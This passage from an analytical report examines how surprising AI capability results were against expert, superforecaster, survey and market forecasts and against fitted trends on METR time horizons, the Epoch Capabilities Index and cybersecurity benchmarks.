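| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours |
| Long-run trend, doubling every 210 days | 3.5 hours |
| 2025 trend, doubling every 135 days | 5.6 hours |

Experts and superforecasters were thus very close to the long-run trend, and well below the faster trend of the previous year.

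On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the record had grown steadily from 1.5 hours to the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours, it would have been about 1.6 hours that day and reached 3.1 hours at the start of December. Mythos was therefore nearly double the level on that path and almost seven months early. The true lead is probably somewhat smaller, because the 1.5-hour record was days or weeks old when the survey opened and METR's estimates for individual models are imprecise.

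The result had already passed the public's median forecast. The record would have to rise by less than 10% in almost eight months to stay below the median expert's forecast at the end of the year. If it followed the long-run trend from Mythos onwards, it would reach about 6.8 hours. The final answer may depend on whether METR's earlier tasks or its new set from November counts.

The survey stayed open until 11 May, so anyone who answered in the last few days could have seen the Mythos result first. An analyst with access to the individual responses should separate those answers from the earlier ones by date. If the late answers moved the medians at all, they made the panel look less surprised than it was.

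Participants in the same wave also forecast when a model would first reach an 80% time horizon of 8 hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2030, compared with 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public. The experts' answer is hard to reconcile with their forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Together, the two answers imply a doubling time of more than three years after 2026, whereas the 2026 forecast alone implies about seven months. Extending the long-run trend from the 1.5-hour record gives 8 hours in September 2027.

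How surprising a result looks depends on which of the experts' forecasts it is compared with. An 8-hour result in September 2027 would be exactly on time for the trend, which the experts had followed in their short-run forecast, but about three years early by their long-run forecast. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, since medians from separate questions need not form a single path, and a person can reasonably trust a trend for eight months but not for four years.

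### When the panel is the judge

Questions about a number, such as a time horizon, are easy to resolve, but broader questions about AI often need a person to judge the outcome. The tournament and LEAP have handled this differently. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so if he does, the surprisal will be 6.6 bits for superforecasters and 3.5 bits for experts.

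LEAP's first wave presented scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Respondents estimated what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues at first reported the average estimates as probabilities, giving rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

Critics objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability, since two experts who disagree sharply about AI can give the same answer. Suppose both experts think that 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened. The first thinks rapid progress is 25% likely and that nobody would choose "rapid" otherwise, and so should expect a share of 22.5%. The second thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely, but that 15% of the panel would choose "rapid" even if it did not happen, and so should also expect 22.5% (0.1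 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%).

The institute accepted the point and corrected its wording within weeks. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction does not fix the answers already collected, because some respondents probably misread the question too, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. If 60% of the panel chooses "rapid" in 2030, the residual will be 37 percentage points, but we won't be able to calculate a surprisal without a distribution.

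A second criticism was that respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option. Even that scenario has AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some respondents had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario. They also defended having the panel decide, arguing that forecasters get no reward for accuracy on a question that nobody can resolve.

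The eighth wave again relied on the panel's judgement but asked for a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that majority forms, the median expert's central date is 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of a majority by 2050, so the date by which the chance reaches 50% is several years later than the headline date of 2050.

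### When the forecasters are the benchmark

In the fifth wave of LEAP, published on 23 February 2026, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the institute's description of the answers as "bullish", because the medians ranged from 2028 to 2033.

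That July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That result looks at least two years earlier than forecast, but the question was about beating superforecasters, and a statistically indistinguishable model could still be slightly worse.

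In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputed the finding. It had not found language models equal to superforecasters in its work for clients, though it conceded that the sample was small. It also cited quarterly competitions in which Metaculus's professional forecasters still led the models by a wide margin. Good Judgment has an interest in this conclusion because its business depends on superforecasters, but the institute's result does not yet settle the question that the panel answered.

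## Open surveys and individual forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Anyone who comes across an open survey can answer it, whereas researchers choose the members of a panel. AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, ran an open survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. AI Digest promoted the survey on Twitter, in its newsletter and through its contacts. Cotra, Greenblatt and Wildeford shared their own forecasts, which may have drawn in some of their followers.

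Epoch AI helped analyse the results and found that the respondents were fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

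### Forecasts and results for 2025

The organisers asked for the best score AI would reach on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld has more than 360 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The organisers also asked about the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

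| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
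| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

More than a third of the people who answered each question also gave a valid 80% interval. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. However, everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result, so this is closer to five tests of calibration than to 684. On revenue, 42% of the intervals missed the result. If nearly all of those were too low and each left a 10% probability above its upper end, about four in ten of the respondents who gave intervals had a tail surprisal of at least 3.3 bits.

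Some of these results are uncertain. The RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the recorded result was 66.3%. A later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error to 12.6 points, and the share of intervals in the table may predate the correction. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after that date are hard to compare.

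Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecaster gave 60% to a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both rose. The median forecast for a high rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons was only 30%, so its surprisal was 1.7 bits when the organisers resolved the question as yes. Epoch thinks respondents underestimated how much models could help people with only basic training. However, OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve this question as ambiguous, in which case the survey would have recorded no surprise about weapons.

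### Why the forecasts missed

The survey page listed 35% as the best score on Cybench. The organisers did not know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast implied a gain of 1.1 in log-odds from 35%. The same gain from 45% would have produced a forecast of 71%, so the outdated figure may account for nearly half of the 20-point miss.

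Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found two other likely causes. Some respondents said only that the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. These respondents were partly forecasting what companies would disclose, and may have expected the models to be more capable than 62% suggests.

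The revenue question had a similar problem. Its $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch later put the three companies' total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying that multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which roughly halves the miss on a logarithmic scale. Epoch's own adjusted estimate is lower, at $19.2 billion, because many respondents described growth of only two to three times a year. Actual revenue grew about 4.8 times.

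Some people may have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the whole year, and 22 were too vague to classify. Epoch doubts the confusion mattered much, since anyone who multiplied the figure on the page would have reached the same answer either way.

Respondents could have made a better forecast from the survey page itself, which mentioned OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. If revenue grew steadily from the annualised $3.6 billion the page gave for August 2024, reaching that total would put OpenAI at about $21 billion a year by December 2025, more than the median respondent expected from all three companies combined. Forecasters did, however, have reason to distrust a company's projection about itself.

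SWE-bench Verified was the one benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents argued that reasoning models suited its tasks, that companies optimised for it, and that scores usually climb quickly once a benchmark is half solved. Epoch finds all three arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that they led to too high a forecast. Faulty questions probably did not cap scores at 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10% and the many models Epoch has tested have together solved 87% of the problems. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped to run the survey, also forecast too high a score in its scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025 and that the best actual score was 74.5%.

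### The o3 announcement in the middle of the survey

On 20 December 2024, with the survey still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. That score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

Epoch puts the median before o3 about 30 points below the final result and the median afterwards about 10 points above it.

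| FrontierMath | Answered before o3 | Answered after o3 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reported score at the time | 2% | 24% | |
| Median forecast | about 10% | about 50% | 40% |
| Result minus forecast | about +30 points | about −10 points | +0.7 points |

The near-perfect median of 40% is therefore not typical of either group. On the survey's leaderboard, 138 people had forecast before o3 and 275 after it. If the FrontierMath forecasts were split in the same proportions and nearly all the early ones were below 40%, the overall median was close to the 25th percentile of the later group. With more early respondents, the survey's respondents would have seemed to underestimate progress in mathematics, even if the beliefs within each group were the same.

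People who answered late started from a score that was slightly too high. That score, 24%, came from OpenAI's own testing, while the final result came from Epoch's, which tends to give lower scores. Epoch's best score for o3 was 18.7%.

The organisers did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem and the question allowed only one. By their rules, the record rose only from 55% to 62% that December. They updated the reference scores on the page several weeks after the launch, and some respondents still reasoned from 55%. To work out what information a respondent had, an analyst would need to know both the date of their answer and which version of the page they saw.

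The announcement also affected who scored well, so a ranking that ignores forecast dates partly rewards people for answering late. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one of its staff, Daniel Kokotajlo, came 41st overall and 8th among those who forecast before o3. Early respondents therefore took only 8 of the top 41 places, compared with about 14 expected from their share of the leaderboard.

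### Whose expectations these were

These respondents were not a representative sample of the AI field, so their median cannot be used to estimate what the typical researcher expected. They followed AI closely enough to find the survey, many probably read the same forecasters, and their timelines were much shorter than those of the experts recruited for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

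It can still serve as a rough upper bound. If people who expect unusually fast progress are surprised by how high a result is, most others would probably have been more surprised. A result below their median is much weaker evidence of what others expected, so the SWE-bench miss does not show that the field as a whole expected too much.

Epoch applies this reasoning to revenue. Its respondents were probably more bullish about near-term AI progress than almost anyone, yet revenue was nearly double their median forecast. Epoch takes this as a sign that AI may be an even bigger deal than people thought. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because someone can be bullish about what AI can do without being bullish about what customers will pay. OpenAI's own projection implied more revenue than the median respondent expected, so some people outside the survey were more optimistic about revenue.

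The results also provide little evidence about whose timelines for human-level machines are right. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups scored about equally well. The group with longer timelines had a small, statistically insignificant advantage. AI Futures Project writes that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest the world is on track for human-level machines in 2030, which was the respondents' median date. Even that cautious inference has little support, because the two groups scored so similarly.

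### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Cotra entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced, and still finished third. She later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish on benchmarks, overestimating almost all of them except FrontierMath. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion and wrote that she had "completely bombed" the question. At first she blamed misreading the question as being about total revenue for 2025, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. She then realised she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading had made no difference.

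Her January 2026 forecasts included a median of $110 billion for the same three companies' annualised revenue in December 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. She also gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five specific tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her assessment of these ten predictions as of 13 August.

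| Area | About 80% likely | Status in August | About 20% likely | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not achieved |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from achieved |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not achieved |
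| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably achieved | Make a game as good as ones she admires | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Achieved | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. At that pace, AI had progressed as far in the seven months since January as she had expected it to by some point between mid-October and late November.

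The count alone does not establish this. If each task had a constant daily chance of being completed, an 80% forecast for the year implies 62% by 13 August, and a 20% forecast implies 13%. She should then have expected about 3.7 of the ten by that date. If the daily chance instead rose in proportion to the time since January, the expected number is about 2.6. Two tasks had clearly been completed, or four on a generous count. Her estimate therefore depends more on how close the remaining tasks seemed and how far AI had advanced in mathematics. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked arguments, though several people doubted that the agents could write the papers well enough on their own.

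Several of the verdicts required judgement. Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable scored it as probably having happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol scored it as not having happened, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. The wording of the Slay the Spire forecast had also changed slightly. The August version compares AI with a top player after 50 hours of practice, a condition missing from the January text. Cotra noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She did not think the faster pace should mechanically raise her probabilities for more extreme events.

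### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. Eli Lifland has the final say on how the questions resolve, as he did for 2025, when he also chose the scoring method and kept his name off the leaderboard.

Manifold, a prediction market site, has markets that match many of the questions. For one of them, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the organisers will calculate the doubling time by taking the models that set a record in the twelve months up to a new record, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons, and dividing $\ln 2$ by its slope. A single lucky measurement affects this figure less than it affects the year's highest horizon, but the figure still depends on the 2025 scores at the start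 of the line. METR revised its tasks in January, which raised the late-2025 horizons and makes later growth look slower.

The early odds implied a median of about 3.9 months, which was faster growth than the survey's organisers had expected. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo shortened his to 4. They wrote that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than they had expected.

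Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* addressed the survey's question about the index. Its odds at first implied a median of about 172, above Cotra's January forecast of 169. The median was about 174 in a later version of the market, but only 28 people had traded by then, so a few confident traders could have moved it.

Markets like these can also lose most of their usefulness if their bands are badly chosen. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the top band ran from 30% to 100% and had 89% of the probability. The actual score of 40.7% therefore had a surprisal of less than 0.2 bits, and a score of 95% would have had the same surprisal.

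Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate of about $175 billion for the generative AI industry's annualised revenue in June 2026. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned more than 63% of that, they had passed Cotra's $110 billion. But reported revenue can rise without customers spending more. When customers buy through cloud platforms, Anthropic reports the full price and OpenAI reports only its share, so a shift of these sales towards Anthropic would raise the reported total.

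How surprising a public opinion result looks depends just as much on the choice of measure. Cotra forecast that optimists about AI would outnumber pessimists by 4 percentage points, with a 20th percentile of −10, based on one pollster's question. The survey uses a YouGov question about benefits and drawbacks, and Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* showed a median of about −14. A result of −14 would match the market's median but could look like a bad miss for Cotra, even though she was forecasting a different poll.

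### What Metaculus adds

A survey records what people thought on the day they answered, but forecasters on Metaculus can revise their distributions until a question closes. The site combines these distributions into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so an analyst can look up what forecasters expected just before a release. The site hides the combined forecast when a question first opens so that the earliest answers do not influence everyone else's.

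Metaculus' scoring encourages people to keep their forecasts current. According to the site's *Scores FAQ*, a forecast stands until its owner changes it, and the final score averages over the whole life of the question, so someone who ignores an important release keeps losing points every day. Metaculus also adds a small uniform probability to every distribution for a numerical question, which keeps the surprisal of any result within the range finite. Because this added layer is 1% as high as a flat forecast, a result's surprisal can exceed its surprisal under a flat forecast by at most about 6.6 bits.

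AI Digest's revenue question also ran on Metaculus as *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024). In mid-March 2025 the median forecast was $17.5 billion, with quartiles of $11.1 billion and $28.3 billion and a 13% chance of more than $40 billion. The eventual total of $30.4 billion was far above the median but only at about the 78th percentile, a tail surprisal of 2.2 bits. The Metaculus estimate later rose to $29.9 billion before the question closed, which left almost no surprise.

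These figures come from just nine forecasters in March and 13 later. Continuous updating helps only if forecasters return to revise their predictions, and on a question with little activity the "current" forecast may be months old.

Metaculus also has a longer record on AI. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of 111 questions with cash prizes, and by June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each result fell in the crowd's final distribution. The outcome percentiles showed no overall bias because the crowd's underestimates of benchmark scores offset its overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI, since the supercomputer ranking used in some questions mostly covers machines for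 numerical simulation.

That is nearly the reverse of the 2025 survey, in which respondents predicted several benchmark results well but badly underestimated revenue. Forecasters who had learned from the tournament to raise their benchmark forecasts and lower their forecasts of commercial growth would have underestimated 2025 revenue by even more.

The tournament's forecasts were only slightly better than chance. About 70% beat a flat distribution, and the average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Accuracy did not improve with more forecasters or with less time until the answer. The largest misses did not come from papers that appeared just before a deadline, as the Minerva miss did in the Hypermind contest. On an earlier series of AI questions, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on the 11 numerical questions. That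 is too few to tell from Prieto's comparison whether the forecasters were better or the questions were easier.

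## Using past trends as the expectation

For most model releases, nobody recorded a forecast of the right quantity for the right date, so an analyst can use the past trend as the baseline. This is a reasonable substitute, since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a simple extension of the trend.

The analyst chooses a quantity to track, preferably one without a ceiling, and decides which models count, such as only those that set a record. They then fit a line to results published before the release, extend it to the release date, and add a prediction interval, the range that should contain the next result with a stated probability. They can report the residual, the gap between the actual result and the line, in points and in months. The analyst should make all these choices before the result is known, because each one can make a release look more or less surprising.

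The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) suits this procedure because it has no fixed maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method behind the index and uses it to make simple forecasts and detect sudden accelerations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Between that release and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 13 reasoning models set ECI records. The straight line Epoch AI fitted to their scores rises by about 14.2 points a year, compared with only about 6 for earlier, non-reasoning models.

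### How wide the interval should be

A new record can miss the extended line because the line is slightly wrong, or because releases scatter around even a correct line. More data makes the line more certain but does not reduce the scatter. For a straight line fitted by least squares to $n$ results, the standard error of a prediction for date $t$ combines the two:

$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i(t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

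Here $s$ is the typical distance of past results from the line, $t_i$ are their dates and $\bar t$ is the average date. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of individual results around the line. The other two terms account for uncertainty about the line itself, which grows as the predicted date moves further from $\bar t$.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, five months after the last record in Epoch's fit. The line gives 167.9 for that day. The scatter around the line is about 1.2 points, and the uncertainty in the line itself is 0.8. The combined uncertainty is 1.4, the square root of the sum of their squares. The 90% interval runs from 165.4 to 170.4.

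Epoch's own interval is almost twice as wide, from 164.4 to 173.9. The simple formula treats every ECI score as exact, but the scores are estimates from incomplete benchmark results. To account for this, Epoch refits the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index, calculates a predictive distribution for each that includes the scatter around the trend, and averages the 500 distributions. Its interval also extends further above the trend line than below it, so a result six points below the line would have been more surprising than one six points above.

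### Claude Fable 5.2 against the trend

A rough estimate needs only the previous record and the slope of the trend. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June. At 14 points a year, the record should have reached about 168 by 9 November. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, nearly 6 points above that estimate and about five months ahead of the trend. The fitted line gives similar figures of 6.1 points and just over five months.

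How surprising that is depends mostly on the interval. Under the simple formula, 174 is more than four standard errors above the line and has a tail surprisal of about 11 bits. Under Epoch's interval, it is almost exactly at the 95th percentile, with a tail surprisal of 4.3 bits. Epoch's figure is the one to use because errors in the scores are too large to ignore.

Some of the surprise had already happened by November. The newsletter gave the previous record as 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, had published Astra's results on 9 September. The trend for that day was 165.5, so Astra accounted for 3.5 of the 6.1 points above trend, and Fable 5.2 added the other 2.6. A new record had to exceed 169, and roughly 40% of Epoch's distribution for November was above that level. Given that Fable 5.2 set a record, a score of 174 or more had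 a probability of about 13%, which is 2.9 bits of surprise instead of 4.3.

Fable 5 was close to the trend. It scored 1.5 points above a line drawn from o1-mini's score, but part of that lead is an artefact, because o1-mini was 0.7 points below Epoch's fitted line and a line drawn from its score starts low and stays low. Epoch's line gives 161.95, which puts Fable 5 half a point ahead, or about two weeks early.

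### GPT-5's score of exactly 150

Epoch's line passes through 150.07 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-5's score is 150.00, but it would have been 150 however good the model was, because GPT-5 is one of the two anchors that fix the scale. A stronger GPT-5 would instead have lowered the scores of the models around it.

A lead measured in months is a residual divided by the slope, so the choice of anchors doesn't affect it. If Epoch had set GPT-5 at 1,000 instead, the residuals and the slope would have grown by the same factor. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14.2 points a year, that implies a doubling about every 130 days, close to the pace METR measured in 2025.

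The anchors affect the uncertainty. GPT-5's score is fixed at 150 by definition, so it has no interval, and models of similar strength have narrow ones. The 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 and 6.4 points wide for Fable 5. A claim about a model far above 150 is therefore less certain than the same claim about a model near 150.

A fairer test of GPT-5 uses only the five records from o1-mini to o3-pro. A line through them predicts 150.5 for 7 August 2025, with a 90% interval from 146.5 to 154.5. GPT-5 was half a point below the prediction, or about two weeks late. It was still on trend by this test, but the interval is so wide that a model three months early or late would also have passed.

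### Hindsight and revised scores

The near-perfect match with Epoch's line was also partly hindsight. That line was fitted to GPT-5 and to seven later records, which nobody had in August 2025. Every result pulls a fitted line towards itself, so residuals from a line that includes the release are too small on average. For example, if Fable 5 were left out of the fit, the line would predict 161.8 for its release date instead of 161.95, and Fable 5 would be 0.7 points above the line instead of 0.5.

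The choice of starting date also relies on hindsight. Epoch's line begins in September 2024 because an analysis it published in April 2026 found that progress had sped up with reasoning models. An analyst in August 2025 might reasonably have fitted a line to every record since GPT-4 in March 2023. That line rises by 11.9 points a year and predicts 147.5 for GPT-5. Against it, GPT-5 would have been 2.5 points ahead, or two and a half months early.

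The same choice matters for Fable 5.2:

| Baseline | Points per year | Expected on 9 November 2026 | Lead in points | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line through records from March 2023 to June 2026 | 13.6 | 166.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Line through records from September 2024 to June 2026 | 14.2 | 167.9 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Line through records from August 2025 to June 2026 | 16.7 | 169.8 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
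| Line through records from September 2024, with GPT-6 Astra added | 14.9 | 169.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Astra's score plus 14 points a year | 14.0 | 171.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Fable 5.2 is ahead of all five baselines, by two to six months. The last row assumes that Astra's whole lead over the trend would persist. Earlier records give little support for that, since the correlation between one record's distance from the trend line and the next record's is only 0.03. Twelve pairs are weak evidence, but they favour the fourth row, which uses everything known before the release and treats part of Astra's lead as scatter.

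Epoch also revises old scores when new benchmark results come in. An earlier table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists o3-pro at 148.75, while the September 2026 table lists it at 147.51. GPT-5 stayed at 150, so its lead over the previous record doubled from 1.25 points to 2.49 long after its release. Fable 5's score later rose 1.5 points from the 161 that the news site ProPakistani reported when the model first took the record.

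For Fable 5.2 this problem could be serious. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gave Astra 166, three points below its score in the November newsletter. If the same revision raised all the leading models by three points, a November score of 174 corresponds to about 171 on the scale used for the September trend line. Fable 5.2's lead would then fall from 6.1 points to 3.1, or less than three months. But the revision may have affected Astra alone, in which case the lead is still 6.1 points. Finding out requires downloading the whole series again on one day, removing the new model and everything released after it, and refitting the line.

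Even this does not remove all hindsight, because the new model's results affect the estimates of how hard the benchmarks are, and therefore the scores of older models. An analyst who wants a baseline without hindsight has to save a copy of the scores before the release.

### Years of progress at once

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied a similar measure to the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and measures it by how many years early the progress came. If $r$ is the past rate of progress per year, $y_0$ the last result, at time $t_0$, and $y$ the new one, at time $t$, the size of the discontinuity is

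$$D=\frac{y-y_0}{r}-(t-t_0)$$

In AI Impacts' example, a technology that had been gaining 2 units a year stood at 600 units five years ago and now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

This measure is the "months early" calculation on a longer scale, with a baseline that starts from the latest result instead of a fitted line. Fable 5.2 has a discontinuity of just under five months if the baseline starts from Fable 5, and about two months if it starts from Astra. The measure therefore splits one large departure from the old trend into several small ones when strong releases follow one another.

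Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case for which AI Impacts considers the trend clear. Their advance in energy released per unit of weight equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they improved explosive power for a given cost, though its cost data were weak. Someone tracking cost would therefore have had much less reason for surprise.

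The size of a surprise can depend heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to past data. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result could not plausibly have continued it, which requires a subjective judgement.

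AI Impacts looked at 38 trends and found that 20 of them contained jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century of progress. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these rates are a loose upper bound for technology in general.

The ten-year threshold does not work well for today's AI. Ten years of progress on the ECI trend would be about 140 points, more than twice the gap between Meta's small LLaMA-7B model of February 2023 and Fable 5. When progress is this fast, a release can be very surprising even if it is less than a year ahead of the trend.

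### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software. Anthropic described the model as a leap in both finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later that month, did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI tested the claim against past trends in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the two skills.

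To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a special version of the ECI. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90% interval: 1 to 5 months). This is strong evidence that Mythos was ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain, and its interval overlaps with GPT-5.5's.

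Epoch also explained why other people had seen no difference between the models. Some of the published results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Other comparisons used benchmarks where both models already scored near the maximum. The gap appeared on newer, harder tests such as ExploitGym, a set of 898 real vulnerabilities. Its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of these could be exploited in the required way, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score. Any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

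No suitable benchmark existed for finding vulnerabilities, so Epoch used public reports of security flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This is a large residual, but much of it may not be due to the model. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

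The developers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, provided a partial check. They had reportedly been using several AI scanners already, and Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. Epoch concluded that both Mythos Preview and earlier models were very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. A proper baseline would be the trend in flaws found per dollar spent searching, but nobody had recorded it.

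### Ahead on one measure, on trend on another

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Fable 5 is the publicly available version of the Mythos model. The same family was about seven months ahead of the past trend in exploiting software, but its public version was only two weeks ahead in general capability. Part of the difference comes from the release date. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5 in April, the general lead was about two and a half months when Anthropic's partners got the model, and most of it was gone by the public release.

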